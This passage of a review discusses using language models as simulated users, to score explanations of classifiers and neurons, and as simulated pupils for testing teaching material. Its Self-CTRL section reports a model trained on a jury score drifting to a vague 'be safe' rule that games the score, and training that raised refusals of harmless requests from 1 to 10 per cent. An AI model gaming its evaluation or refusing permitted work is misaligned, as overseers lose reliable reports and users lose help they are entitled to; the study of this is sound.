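A simulator that always gives the true label matches all of the correct outputs (a = 1) and none of the errors (b = 0), so it scores 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires a + b = 1.4, and since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4. If the simulator matches 90 per cent of the correct outputs, it must match half of the errors to reach 0.7.

The simulator can predict some of the classifier's mistakes without knowing the classifier, because they are easy for anyone to make. The biographies came in groups of occupations that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. If a surgeon's biography is mostly about general medicine, the classifier and the simulator may both take it for a physician's. Balancing right and wrong outputs therefore doesn't work when the errors are predictable from the text.

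The simulators also relied on their own judgement on IMDb film reviews, but with the opposite result. Without examples, all four gave the true label for more than 90 per cent of reviews. With or without explanations, they matched the classifier's predictions on only 45 to 53 per cent, about chance.

Explanations made little difference to the scores. For three of the four simulators, average scores were about 64 to 68 per cent with or without them. Concepts generally added 1 to 3 points. Attributions gave a statistically significant gain only with Qwen, and rationales did not reliably help any simulator. Every kind of explanation lowered the average score of Llama, whose predictions matched the classifiers' least often.

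Very different explanations could produce the same score. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one concept from a sparse autoencoder counted in favour of "dentist" and was described by words like "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". A concept from singular value decomposition counted against "dentist" and was described by "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Qwen averaged 71.2 per cent with either method.

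The test found no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs of attribution methods, so its ranking cannot help a researcher choose a method for human users. LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

The explanations may have added so little because they contain little that the simulator could not work out for itself, or because the simulator neglects them in favour of the easier task of judging the text. Poché and colleagues lean towards the second reason, but note that their results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on texts labelled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators did worse without them. When the researchers explicitly told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even if it disagreed, scores generally fell.

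A simulator's small gain from explanations could still match the gain for people. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, people who could already judge reviews of books and beers also gained almost nothing from explanations. But the simulator's result only carries over to people whose knowledge of the task matches what the simulator has learned, and a language model may be far better than the intended user at recognising the signs of a surgeon's biography.

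### Naming the class beats explaining the classifier

Anonymising the class names was supposed to force the simulator to use the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that gave only the real name of each class, such as the concept "surgeon" for "Class_0", and no information about how the classifier works.

With anonymised names, this explanation beat every real method. It scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder, which came second. With the real names visible, it added only 0.2 points.

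The sparse autoencoder therefore gained about 11.6 points under anonymisation, less than the simulator could gain just from learning what the labels meant, so its entire gain could have come from that. Withholding explanations at test time does not prevent this form of label leakage, because a simulator that has learned what "Class_0" means can use that knowledge on every new text. Removing the class names from the explanations would not help much either, because "dentistry" and "teeth" identify a class almost as well as "dentist" does.

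Hiding the names also makes the task less like the one a human user faces, because someone who wants to understand an occupation classifier knows what its labels mean.

Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation that only leaks the labels, as a baseline that any real method should beat. They also recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately, and reporting effect sizes as well as significance. Their last recommendation seems the most important: to use new or difficult tasks that prior knowledge cannot solve. The film classifier that relies on scores like "4/10" would be a good example.

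The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use reasoning, so the results may not hold for larger models. A more capable model might be better at applying a rule that conflicts with its own classifications. But it would also be better at classifying the texts on its own, so using a larger model might not solve the problem.

### The evidence that simulators resemble people

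Papers that use LLM simulators often cite a 2024 workshop paper by De Bona and colleagues as evidence that the simulators' results match those of human studies. Poché and colleagues cite it in *ConSim* for "high correlations with human performance". De Bona and colleagues used seven language models in place of the participants in an earlier user study that compared counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but the match varied by model and by settings such as how much of the session a model could remember.

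This evidence is encouraging but narrow. One user study with two kinds of explanation cannot show that simulators would rank a dozen methods as people do. If the models' training data included the published study, they may also have reproduced its conclusions more easily than they would those of a new study. De Bona and colleagues did not test the concept methods that ConSim ranks, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank them similarly.

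### Predicting answers to altered questions

Another kind of test is to predict a model's answer when the question changes. In 2023, Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied this idea to language models' own explanations, using the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets a reader predict such answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that explanations often misled readers in this way, and that an explanation's plausibility did not indicate whether it would mislead them.

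Their test had no condition without explanations, so it could not measure how much explanations helped. Hong and Roth added one in January 2026 and gave the test to people and language models. They used yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, and produced follow-up questions in seven ways. In three of these, language models wrote the questions freely. The other four made more controlled changes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

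Twenty-eight volunteers, mostly regular users of language models, predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. In the first round they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer to it and the follow-up question. In the second they also saw GPT-4's reasoning trace or a justification it had written afterwards, and their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

The gain is very small: 14 more correct answers out of 700 predictions per round, or 2 percentage points. If the rounds were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. Participants seem to have answered the same questions twice, which makes the comparison more precise. But no control group answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try.

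The participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. In other cases a persuasive detail led participants to abandon a correct prediction.

Language models seemed to benefit far more than people. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 31 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no.

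This difference alone can produce a large gain. In one condition, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers with the help of its reasoning traces:

| | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which it guessed | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 48.8% | 69.3% |

The traces raised GPT-4.1's overall accuracy by 20.5 points, but its accuracy when it did guess rose by only 4.2. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have been 48.8 + 20.5 = 69.3 per cent without the traces and 69.3 + 10.1 = 79.4 per cent with them, so the gain would have halved to about 10 points. The traces did help GPT-4.1, but much of the measured benefit came from its answering more often.

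People and language models also disagreed about individual questions. On the questions that people answered, the language model made the same prediction as people 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. Those figures match the averages for the weaker model. GPT-4.1 was the better predictor but agreed with people no more often; its agreement averages only about 57 per cent in both rounds in the published breakdown by question type.

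Agreement of 60 per cent is not much higher than two predictors with independent errors would reach. If one is right 61 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, they will agree on about 54 per cent of yes-or-no questions. A simulator with so little agreement would also be of little use for statistical correction.

The type of follow-up question also affected people and GPT-4.1 differently. People gained most, 6 points, on questions with an added fact. GPT-4.1 gained least on these, between 1 and 2 points with GPT-4's explanations, because it already predicted about 81 per cent of the answers without explanations. With 100 human predictions per type, the human figure is too uncertain to establish a reversal, but it doesn't support using GPT-4.1 to choose among question types.

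### Highlights, reasoning traces and a missing passage

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared feature attributions with rationales and reasoning traces. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or replied that the passage contained no answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth turned the attributions into sentences with fixed wording, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", and also had GPT-4o-mini reword them.

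They also used the same explanations to train a student, in a version of Pruthi and colleagues' test. For two of the explained models, the table shows the gain in the percentage of answers that the simulator or student predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Simulator, Llama-3 | Simulator, Mistral | Student, Llama-3 | Student, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 24.0 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
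| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Same sentence plus most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Justification written afterwards | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Hong and Roth conclude that sentences are more useful than single words and that reasoning traces are the most useful. Much of this may simply be because a quoted sentence or a reasoning trace gives the simulator part of the passage, which it needs to answer the second question. The paper's general description of the test includes the passage, but the prompts in its appendix give the simulator the two questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage.

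One of the published examples fits this reading. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator first predicted that the model would answer 1890. The simulator then received the reasoning trace, which included the fact that the passage contained only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, and it correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. A simulator that had read the passage would have been very unlikely to predict 1890.

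Other results support this. Averaged over all combinations of the three models, reasoning from a different model raised accuracy by 19.6 points and the explained model's own reasoning raised it by 21.5, so only about 2 points seem to depend on whose reasoning it was. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy on Llama-3's answers by 4.5 points. The trained student, which had the passage at test time, gained nothing from highlighted sentences.

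The missing passage cannot explain every result. Adding the most important word to the most important sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama-3, even though it removed no information. DeepSeek-R1, the second simulator, gained only 3.9 points from the sentence, compared with 16.9 for GPT-5-mini. Two simulators can therefore both benefit from an explanation, but one can gain about four times as much as the other. Both gained most from reasoning traces, and this is the most reliable result of the comparison.

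Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations from every model they tested helped other language models predict its behaviour. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points. They also report a normalised gain, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

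A simulator that is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, a normalised gain of one third. Normalised gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, and for the best models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion held with different simulators, prompts and baselines. Larger models did not reliably explain themselves better past a modest level of ability.

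Mayne and colleagues treat these gains as evidence of faithfulness, but an explanation can be informative without being faithful. The predictors were also language models, so the result does not show that people would gain as much. In Hong and Roth's January study, people gained 2 points.

### Scoring descriptions of single neurons

Researchers use LLM simulators to check descriptions of a network's smallest parts as well. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 saw passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each word, a number that indicates how strongly the neuron responds. A simulator then received only the description and some text, and predicted the activations. The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers:

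score = correlation(predicted activations, real activations)

More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, which is about one in 300.

The simulator's prior knowledge is less of a problem here than in ConSim. A language model can judge a film review without an explanation, but it has little basis for predicting which words a particular neuron responds to until the prompt includes the neuron's description.

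The score depends heavily on the choice of text. Suppose a neuron responds only to "Paris", and the description reads "French cities", which is too broad. In a text of 100 words that mentions Paris ten times and no other French city, the simulator predicts the activations perfectly and the correlation is 1. If ten of the other words name Lyon or Marseille, the simulator wrongly predicts a response to those too, and the correlation falls to 0.67.

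Bills and colleagues found that people tended to prefer descriptions with higher scores. This preference is some evidence for the method, but it does not show that people could use a description to predict a neuron's activity.

Later methods mostly simplify the simulator's task. In detection scoring, which Paulo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the simulator only decides whether each passage activates the neuron or feature at all. This takes much less compute than predicting a number for every word. It is also a task most people could do, whereas few could estimate hundreds of activations.

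Written descriptions do not always help a simulator more than raw words. In the ConSim replication, Poché and colleagues compared descriptions written by a language model with lists of the most activating words. Qwen scored significantly higher with the lists in five of six kinds of prompt. But half of the six kinds had anonymised class names, and a list like "dentistry, dentist, dental" may just have revealed them better.

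### Training a model on a simulator's score

Once a language model can score explanations automatically, developers can train other models to raise the score. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to models' descriptions of their own behaviour. The model writes a rule r about how it handles a type of request and, separately, a response y to a request of that type. A scoring function φ(r, y) measures how well the two agree. Reinforcement learning then changes the rules to fit the responses, the responses to fit the rules, or both.

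In their first experiment, the researchers trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and asked it to state each coin's probability of heads. They scored each answer by the likelihood of the model's own flips under the stated probability, which required no language model. On coins left out of this training, R², a measure of how closely stated probabilities match the model's flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model cannot raise this score with a vague answer, because it has to give a number.

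The second experiment concerned requests that a model might refuse, such as those that encourage discrimination. The score came from a jury of language-model judges, who decided whether each response complied with the stated rule. On its own, this training often led the model towards the rule "be safe" for every situation. That rule scores well because nearly any response can count as compliant with it, but nobody could use it to predict what the model will refuse.

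Pres and colleagues added several safeguards. Each rule had to specify what the model would and would not write, and under what conditions. The jurors followed different ethical theories, because a vague rule should divide them more than a precise one. In training that changed the responses, another judge penalised refusals the rule did not call for, because a model whose rule was to refuse everything would also be perfectly consistent if it always refused.

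To check the results, the researchers had a different language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, predict whether the trained model would refuse 400 borderline requests. When training changed only the rules, their normalised gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, Gemini used the rules to write requests that the model ought to refuse. The model refused 36 per cent of them before training and 92 per cent after. These large improvements show that a model outside the jury could also use the rules.

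When only the responses were trained, the jury judged rules and responses to be more consistent than before, but Gemini's normalised gain from the rules fell to −0.29, meaning that the rules now made its predictions worse. The researchers point out that this training leaves the rules as vague as they were, and that different models can read a vague rule differently. The training did make the model safer in one respect, as the success rate of attacks that try to elicit harmful responses fell from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

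A flawed proxy does more damage as a training target than as a measuring tool. When a researcher compares a few existing methods, a weakness in the score matters only if one of the methods happens to exploit it. Training, however, pushes a method towards whatever raises the score. If developers trained a concept method on ConSim's anonymised test, the method would earn the highest reward for naming the classes.

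The safeguards in Self-CTRL worked against weaknesses the researchers had noticed, and only when the training data contained suitable cases. Qwen3-8B complied with most requests, so its training included few refusals, and a vague rule could score as well as a specific one. Pres and colleagues expect the method to miss rare behaviours, and did not test it on adversarial requests.

Gemini's predictions are a much better check than the jury's score because Gemini took no part in the training. But Gemini is also a language model, so it and the model it predicts may share assumptions about harmful requests that a human reader would need spelled out. The rules are only two or three sentences long, so it would be easy to test this by showing them to people and asking which requests the model will refuse.

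## Simulated students in tests of teaching material

Teaching material also explains something, but its topic is a school subject rather than a model's outputs. A program can take the same lesson and test as a pupil, and researchers often have records of how pupils did. This allows the most direct comparison between artificial and human learners.

### Programs that learn rules from a few examples

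In *Two pseudo-students* (1991), VanLehn argued that designers of teaching material too rarely test drafts and repair the faults before release. He proposed testing drafts on machine-learning programs. His program Sierra learned subtraction from examples. According to *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2025), it reproduced and explained more of pupils' mistakes than earlier case-by-case analyses had.

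*Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) describes a later program, SimStudent. A tutor shows it a step or tells it whether its own step was right. Given the equation 2x = 8 and the demonstration "divide 2", SimStudent looks for operations that would produce this step, such as taking the number in front of x and placing it after the word "divide". It then generalises where to find that number, and uses its right and wrong attempts to learn when the rule applies.

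SimStudent can learn a wrong rule from a correct example, as pupils do. Suppose the tutor says that "subtract 5" is a good next step for 3x + 5 = 7. A learner who sees only the number 5, and not the term +5, may conclude that the rule is to subtract whatever number is there. On 4x − 2 = 5, that learner subtracts 2, a common mistake among beginners. SimStudent predicted pupils' errors much better when Koedinger and colleagues gave it only weak prior knowledge of algebra. With strong prior knowledge, it almost never made pupils' common mistakes.

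A learning curve plots a learner's error rate on a skill against the number of times the learner has practised it. These programs learn from a handful of problems, so researchers can give them the same exercises as pupils, in the same order and with the same feedback, and compare the resulting curves. A reinforcement learner that needs tens of thousands of problems makes no useful progress in the ten or twenty that a pupil completes. The comparison is also strict, because researchers don't fit the program to pupils' results before running it on the exercises.

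In *Model Human Learners*, MacLellan (2025) used such a program to reproduce two experiments with people. In the first, 79 students practised adding and multiplying fractions, either in blocks of one problem type or with the types mixed. Mixing halved the students' odds of solving a practice problem but multiplied their odds on the later test by 2.35. The program showed the same pattern, with mixing multiplying its odds by 0.40 during practice and by 7.75 on the test.

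The second experiment used number puzzles with a hidden rule. People did better when only the correct rule gave a whole number. The researchers who ran it suggested that this was because whole numbers are easier to calculate with. MacLellan's program calculates with fractions just as easily, but it benefited too, which counts against their explanation. A network trained only for accuracy would have been of little use for testing that explanation.

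The program predicted which condition would do better in each experiment, but not the scores. It got every first fraction problem wrong, while students got 54 per cent wrong because many of them already knew some fractions. Two experiments are a small test, since random guesses would get both right one time in four. The human results also existed before the simulation. Koedinger and colleagues consider a new randomised experiment, run after the simulation, the most reliable check, but none of the SimStudent studies they describe had one.

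A more basic limit is that these programs, which learn from worked steps and feedback, can't read a paragraph that explains why one needs a common denominator.

### Predicting a score and learning from a lesson

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) first tried to use language models as simulated students. They told GPT-4 that it was an ignorant student watching a video on systems of equations, gave it the transcript a few sentences at a time, and tested it on 14 word problems. After six sentences, it solved about 40 per cent of the problems. The published transcript contains no equation until several sentences later, so GPT-4 can't have learned the method from those six sentences.

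He-Yueya and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 predict a pupil's test score, as an experienced teacher might, rather than behave like a pupil. The model received a description of the pupil, with two algebra skills rated from 1 to 5, and the material the pupil had studied. It estimated the probability that the pupil would answer each test question correctly, and the average of these probabilities was the predicted score.

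Researchers checked GPT-3.5's forecasts of pupils' learning against two known effects. The first is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices can become useless or even harmful to people who know more. In an experiment with 42 Australian pupils, the less knowledgeable half learned more from worked examples than from unaided practice, while the rest showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 predicted the same pattern for 120 invented pupils, so it reproduced the disappearance of the benefit but not any harm to experts. It also reproduced the variability effect, in which varied problems help pupils who study worked solutions but not those who must solve everything themselves.

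GPT-3.5's training data probably described both effects. He-Yueya and colleagues reply that they wrote new materials in a different area of mathematics and gave the model no hint of the original studies. This makes it less likely that the model recognised a particular experiment. But a model can learn from its training data that worked examples help beginners and apply this to new worksheets, even if it cannot discover an effect nobody has described.

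A model that predicts scores can also miss faults that a learner would run into. He-Yueya and colleagues had GPT-4 write worksheets that would raise GPT-3.5's predicted score. One worksheet they print has a predicted score of 87 out of 100, but none of its three problems has a whole-number answer. The first requires 6.75 zebras. A pupil who solved it correctly might well conclude that they had made a mistake, but GPT-3.5 could predict a score without solving the problems.

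Fifty-six people with teaching experience compared ten of the worksheets in pairs. Their preferences correlated with the predicted scores (0.66), although they often saw little difference between worksheets that GPT-3.5 scored from 60 to 90. No pupils used the worksheets, so the correlation shows only that the participants' judgments tended to agree with the model's predictions. He-Yueya and colleagues recommend the method only as a coarse first check.

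### Why a model cannot easily act ignorant

GPT-4's sudden grasp of algebra is an example of what *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls the competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. A model told to play a student who has not learned algebra still has the parameters that solve equations, because the instruction changes only its input. Removing the algebra would mean finding it among billions of parameters that also serve other purposes. Developers have also trained the model to be correct and to fix its own mistakes, which works against the role.

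Neural networks simulating pupils often use knowledge that the pupils lack. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compares simulated pupils with real ones in tutoring dialogues, at points where the real pupil made a mistake. Four standard simulators made no error on 82 to 93 per cent of those turns. For example, one pupil expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, forgetting to multiply the 4, but all four simulators expanded it correctly. The paper's own system first predicts the pupil's state, including the likely error, and then writes a reply to match. It reproduced this mistake, and it made errors on 52 per cent of such turns in one collection of dialogues and 76 per cent in another.

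Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated pupil beyond making enough mistakes. The pupil who always subtracts the number can illustrate them. First, the simulated pupil must apply the misconception wherever it is relevant, so it should get both 4x − 2 = 5 and 7y − 3 = 11 wrong. Second, its errors must follow from the stated gap in its knowledge and stay the same when someone rewords the problem. Third, it must perform at its assumed level elsewhere, without expert shortcuts or random blunders, so it should get 3x + 5 = 7 right because the faulty rule happens to work there.

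Yuan and colleagues also want researchers to state what the simulated pupil knows and can use at each moment, where its systematic errors come from, and how teaching changes its state. They grade these statements in five levels:

- E0: the researchers specify nothing.
- E1: the pupil has fixed knowledge and does not learn.
- E2: its knowledge grows with an outside signal, such as its place in the curriculum.
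- E3: a stable set of misconceptions or incomplete procedures causes its errors.
- E4: researchers have learned or calibrated both its knowledge and the way it changes from records of real pupils.

He-Yueya and colleagues' "initially ignorant" student would be close to E0. For studies of learning, Yuan and colleagues recommend combining a language model with a separate record of the pupil's knowledge and an explicit rule for updating it. The simulated pupil should progress gradually, and may get worse when prompts it relied on are removed. Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments to test whether this design keeps the model's own knowledge from leaking through.

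Even a realistic learning curve would not show that a model can stand in for a human learner. In *TutorGym* (2025), Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan put two language models through exercises in 30 mathematics tutoring programs, adding each graded attempt to the prompt. The models' average error rates fell in much the same way as those of 192 human learners. But the models had already seen more mathematics in training than anyone sees in a lifetime. Weitekamp and colleagues suspect that the graded attempts mostly taught the models where and in what order to enter answers. If so, the curves were similar even though the models, unlike the people, learned little mathematics from the exercises.

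### Testing slides on unfamiliar languages

Researchers can choose a subject the model has never learned instead of making it forget one. *SLATE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 puzzles from linguistics olympiads, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Ten language models wrote slides to teach the rules of each puzzle. The student was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images.

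The student answered the puzzle's questions before seeing the slides (the pretest) and again with them (the posttest). It then answered new questions, some applying a rule in a familiar pattern and others requiring it to generalise further. Subtracting the pretest score removes what the student could already do, so the gain should measure what the slides contributed.

The student scored 23.8 per cent on the pretest. Slides by Claude Opus 4.7 raised this score by 5.5 points, the most of any system, and slides by four of the ten systems lowered it. On the new questions, the student scored 31 to 42 per cent when the pattern was familiar and 11 to 16 per cent when it was not. Across the ten systems, the gain correlated more strongly with ratings of lesson design (rank correlation 0.72) than with ratings of accuracy (0.38), though ten systems are too few for a firm comparison.

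As a control, Wu and colleagues kept the slides' layout but replaced the content with material from unrelated languages, and the gain disappeared. Format and length therefore can't explain the gain, though they might explain the one in the distillation experiments with swapped traces.

Other features of the test make the gains harder to interpret. The student still had the slides in its prompt during the posttest, so it could look things up instead of remembering them. In the puzzle on Wik-Mungkan, an Australian language, it could look up answers directly. The instructions for those slides list "ngangk min" as "happy" and "ngangk way" as "sad" among the rules to teach. These are the answers to both new questions with a familiar pattern, and one of them is also an answer in the posttest. This puzzle produced the largest gain, from 4 to 72 per cent.

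Wu and colleagues also describe all the languages as having a negligible presence on the internet, but the languages include Turkish, Dutch and Yoruba, which each have tens of millions of speakers. For puzzles in those languages, a slide may only help the student retrieve something it learned in training.

The results also depended on which model played the student. With Claude's slides, three models gained 4 to 5 points, while a fourth, the smallest, lost 1.4. Wu and colleagues liken this to the expertise reversal effect, but that effect is the opposite: more expert learners stop benefiting from guidance.

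Unlike most researchers who use simulated learners, Wu and colleagues also tested people. Thirty linguistics undergraduates in China, ten assigned to each of three systems, each studied slides for three puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Slides by | People, pretest | People, posttest | Model, pretest | Model, posttest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.2 | 31.8 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
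| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 21.3 |

People and the model ranked the three systems in the same order, and both did worse after Gemini's slides. Wu and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with a p-value below 0.001, but two orderings of three systems will match by chance one time in six. The three systems were also chosen because they had ranked first, fifth and tenth with the model, so the pilot cannot show whether people would agree with the model about systems ranked closer together. The results for individual puzzles are better evidence. Human and model scores moved in the same direction in 72 of 84 puzzle-system pairs, although each human score came from a single participant.

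People gained almost three times as much as the model from Opus's slides and about six times as much from Sonnet's. The pilot gives some support to using the model to find slides that do harm and to separate very good ones from very bad ones, but not to using it to estimate how much a class will learn.

### Pupils' opinions of feedback

Asking pupils what they think of an explanation is easier than testing what they learned from it, and researchers have begun to simulate these opinions as well. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama et al., 2026) used ratings from 321 Japanese pupils aged 15 or 16, who had answered biology questions and rated the feedback on six criteria, such as ease of understanding. There were six types of feedback, including one that emphasised keywords and one meant to cover everything relevant.

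Six language models rated the same feedback. Furuhashi and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the 36 combinations of feedback type and criterion and calculated the rank correlation between each model's averages and the pupils'. They then repeated the test with pupils' personality traits in the prompt.

| Model | Without personality traits | With personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
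| Gemma-4-31B | 0.563 | 0.687 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.532 | 0.098 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 0.434 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.353 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.057 | 0.158 |

Even the higher figures may overstate the models' accuracy. If everyone rates feedback higher for trustworthiness than for new knowledge, a model that does the same will correlate well with their ratings even if it can't predict which type of feedback pupils prefer. For individual pupils' ratings, the correlation was only around 0.1 for many models. It rose to at most 0.48 when the prompt included six of the pupil's other ratings.

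The models most often overrated feedback meant to cover everything. A researcher who relied on them would tend to choose longer, more detailed explanations than pupils want.

Hase and Bansal's study showed, however, that ratings do not measure learning. Furuhashi and colleagues did not test whether pupils learned more from the feedback they rated highly. Qwen3-VL-8B, the weakest model in the table, was also the student in SLATE, where it ranked three sets of slides in the same order as people's test results. A model may predict opinions poorly and still be useful as a learner, or the reverse.

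### Readers with different backgrounds

A single simulated pupil also cannot represent every reader. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Participants who did not know the intended level identified it for about half of GPT-4's explanations, compared with the third expected from guessing. They identified it for 79 per cent of the explanations that the researchers had collected from websites. Participants took most of GPT-4's explanations to be at high-school level, whatever the intended level.

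In a second study, people at each level of education read explanations of 40 questions. An explanation counted as informative if the reader said it introduced something new that connected with what they already knew. The websites' explanations were informative about 20 per cent more often than GPT-4's. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, who found its graduate-level explanations informative only 19 per cent of the time.

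These were readers' own reports, not test results, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the definition explains why the choice of simulated pupil matters. An account of light scattering can be too simple for a physicist and too technical for someone who left school at ten. Similarly, a hint about a film classifier's "stars" is useful only to a reader who knows what stars mean in a review. A simulated pupil that has hidden knowledge of the physics will easily follow both a simple account and a technical one, so its results can't help a teacher choose between them.
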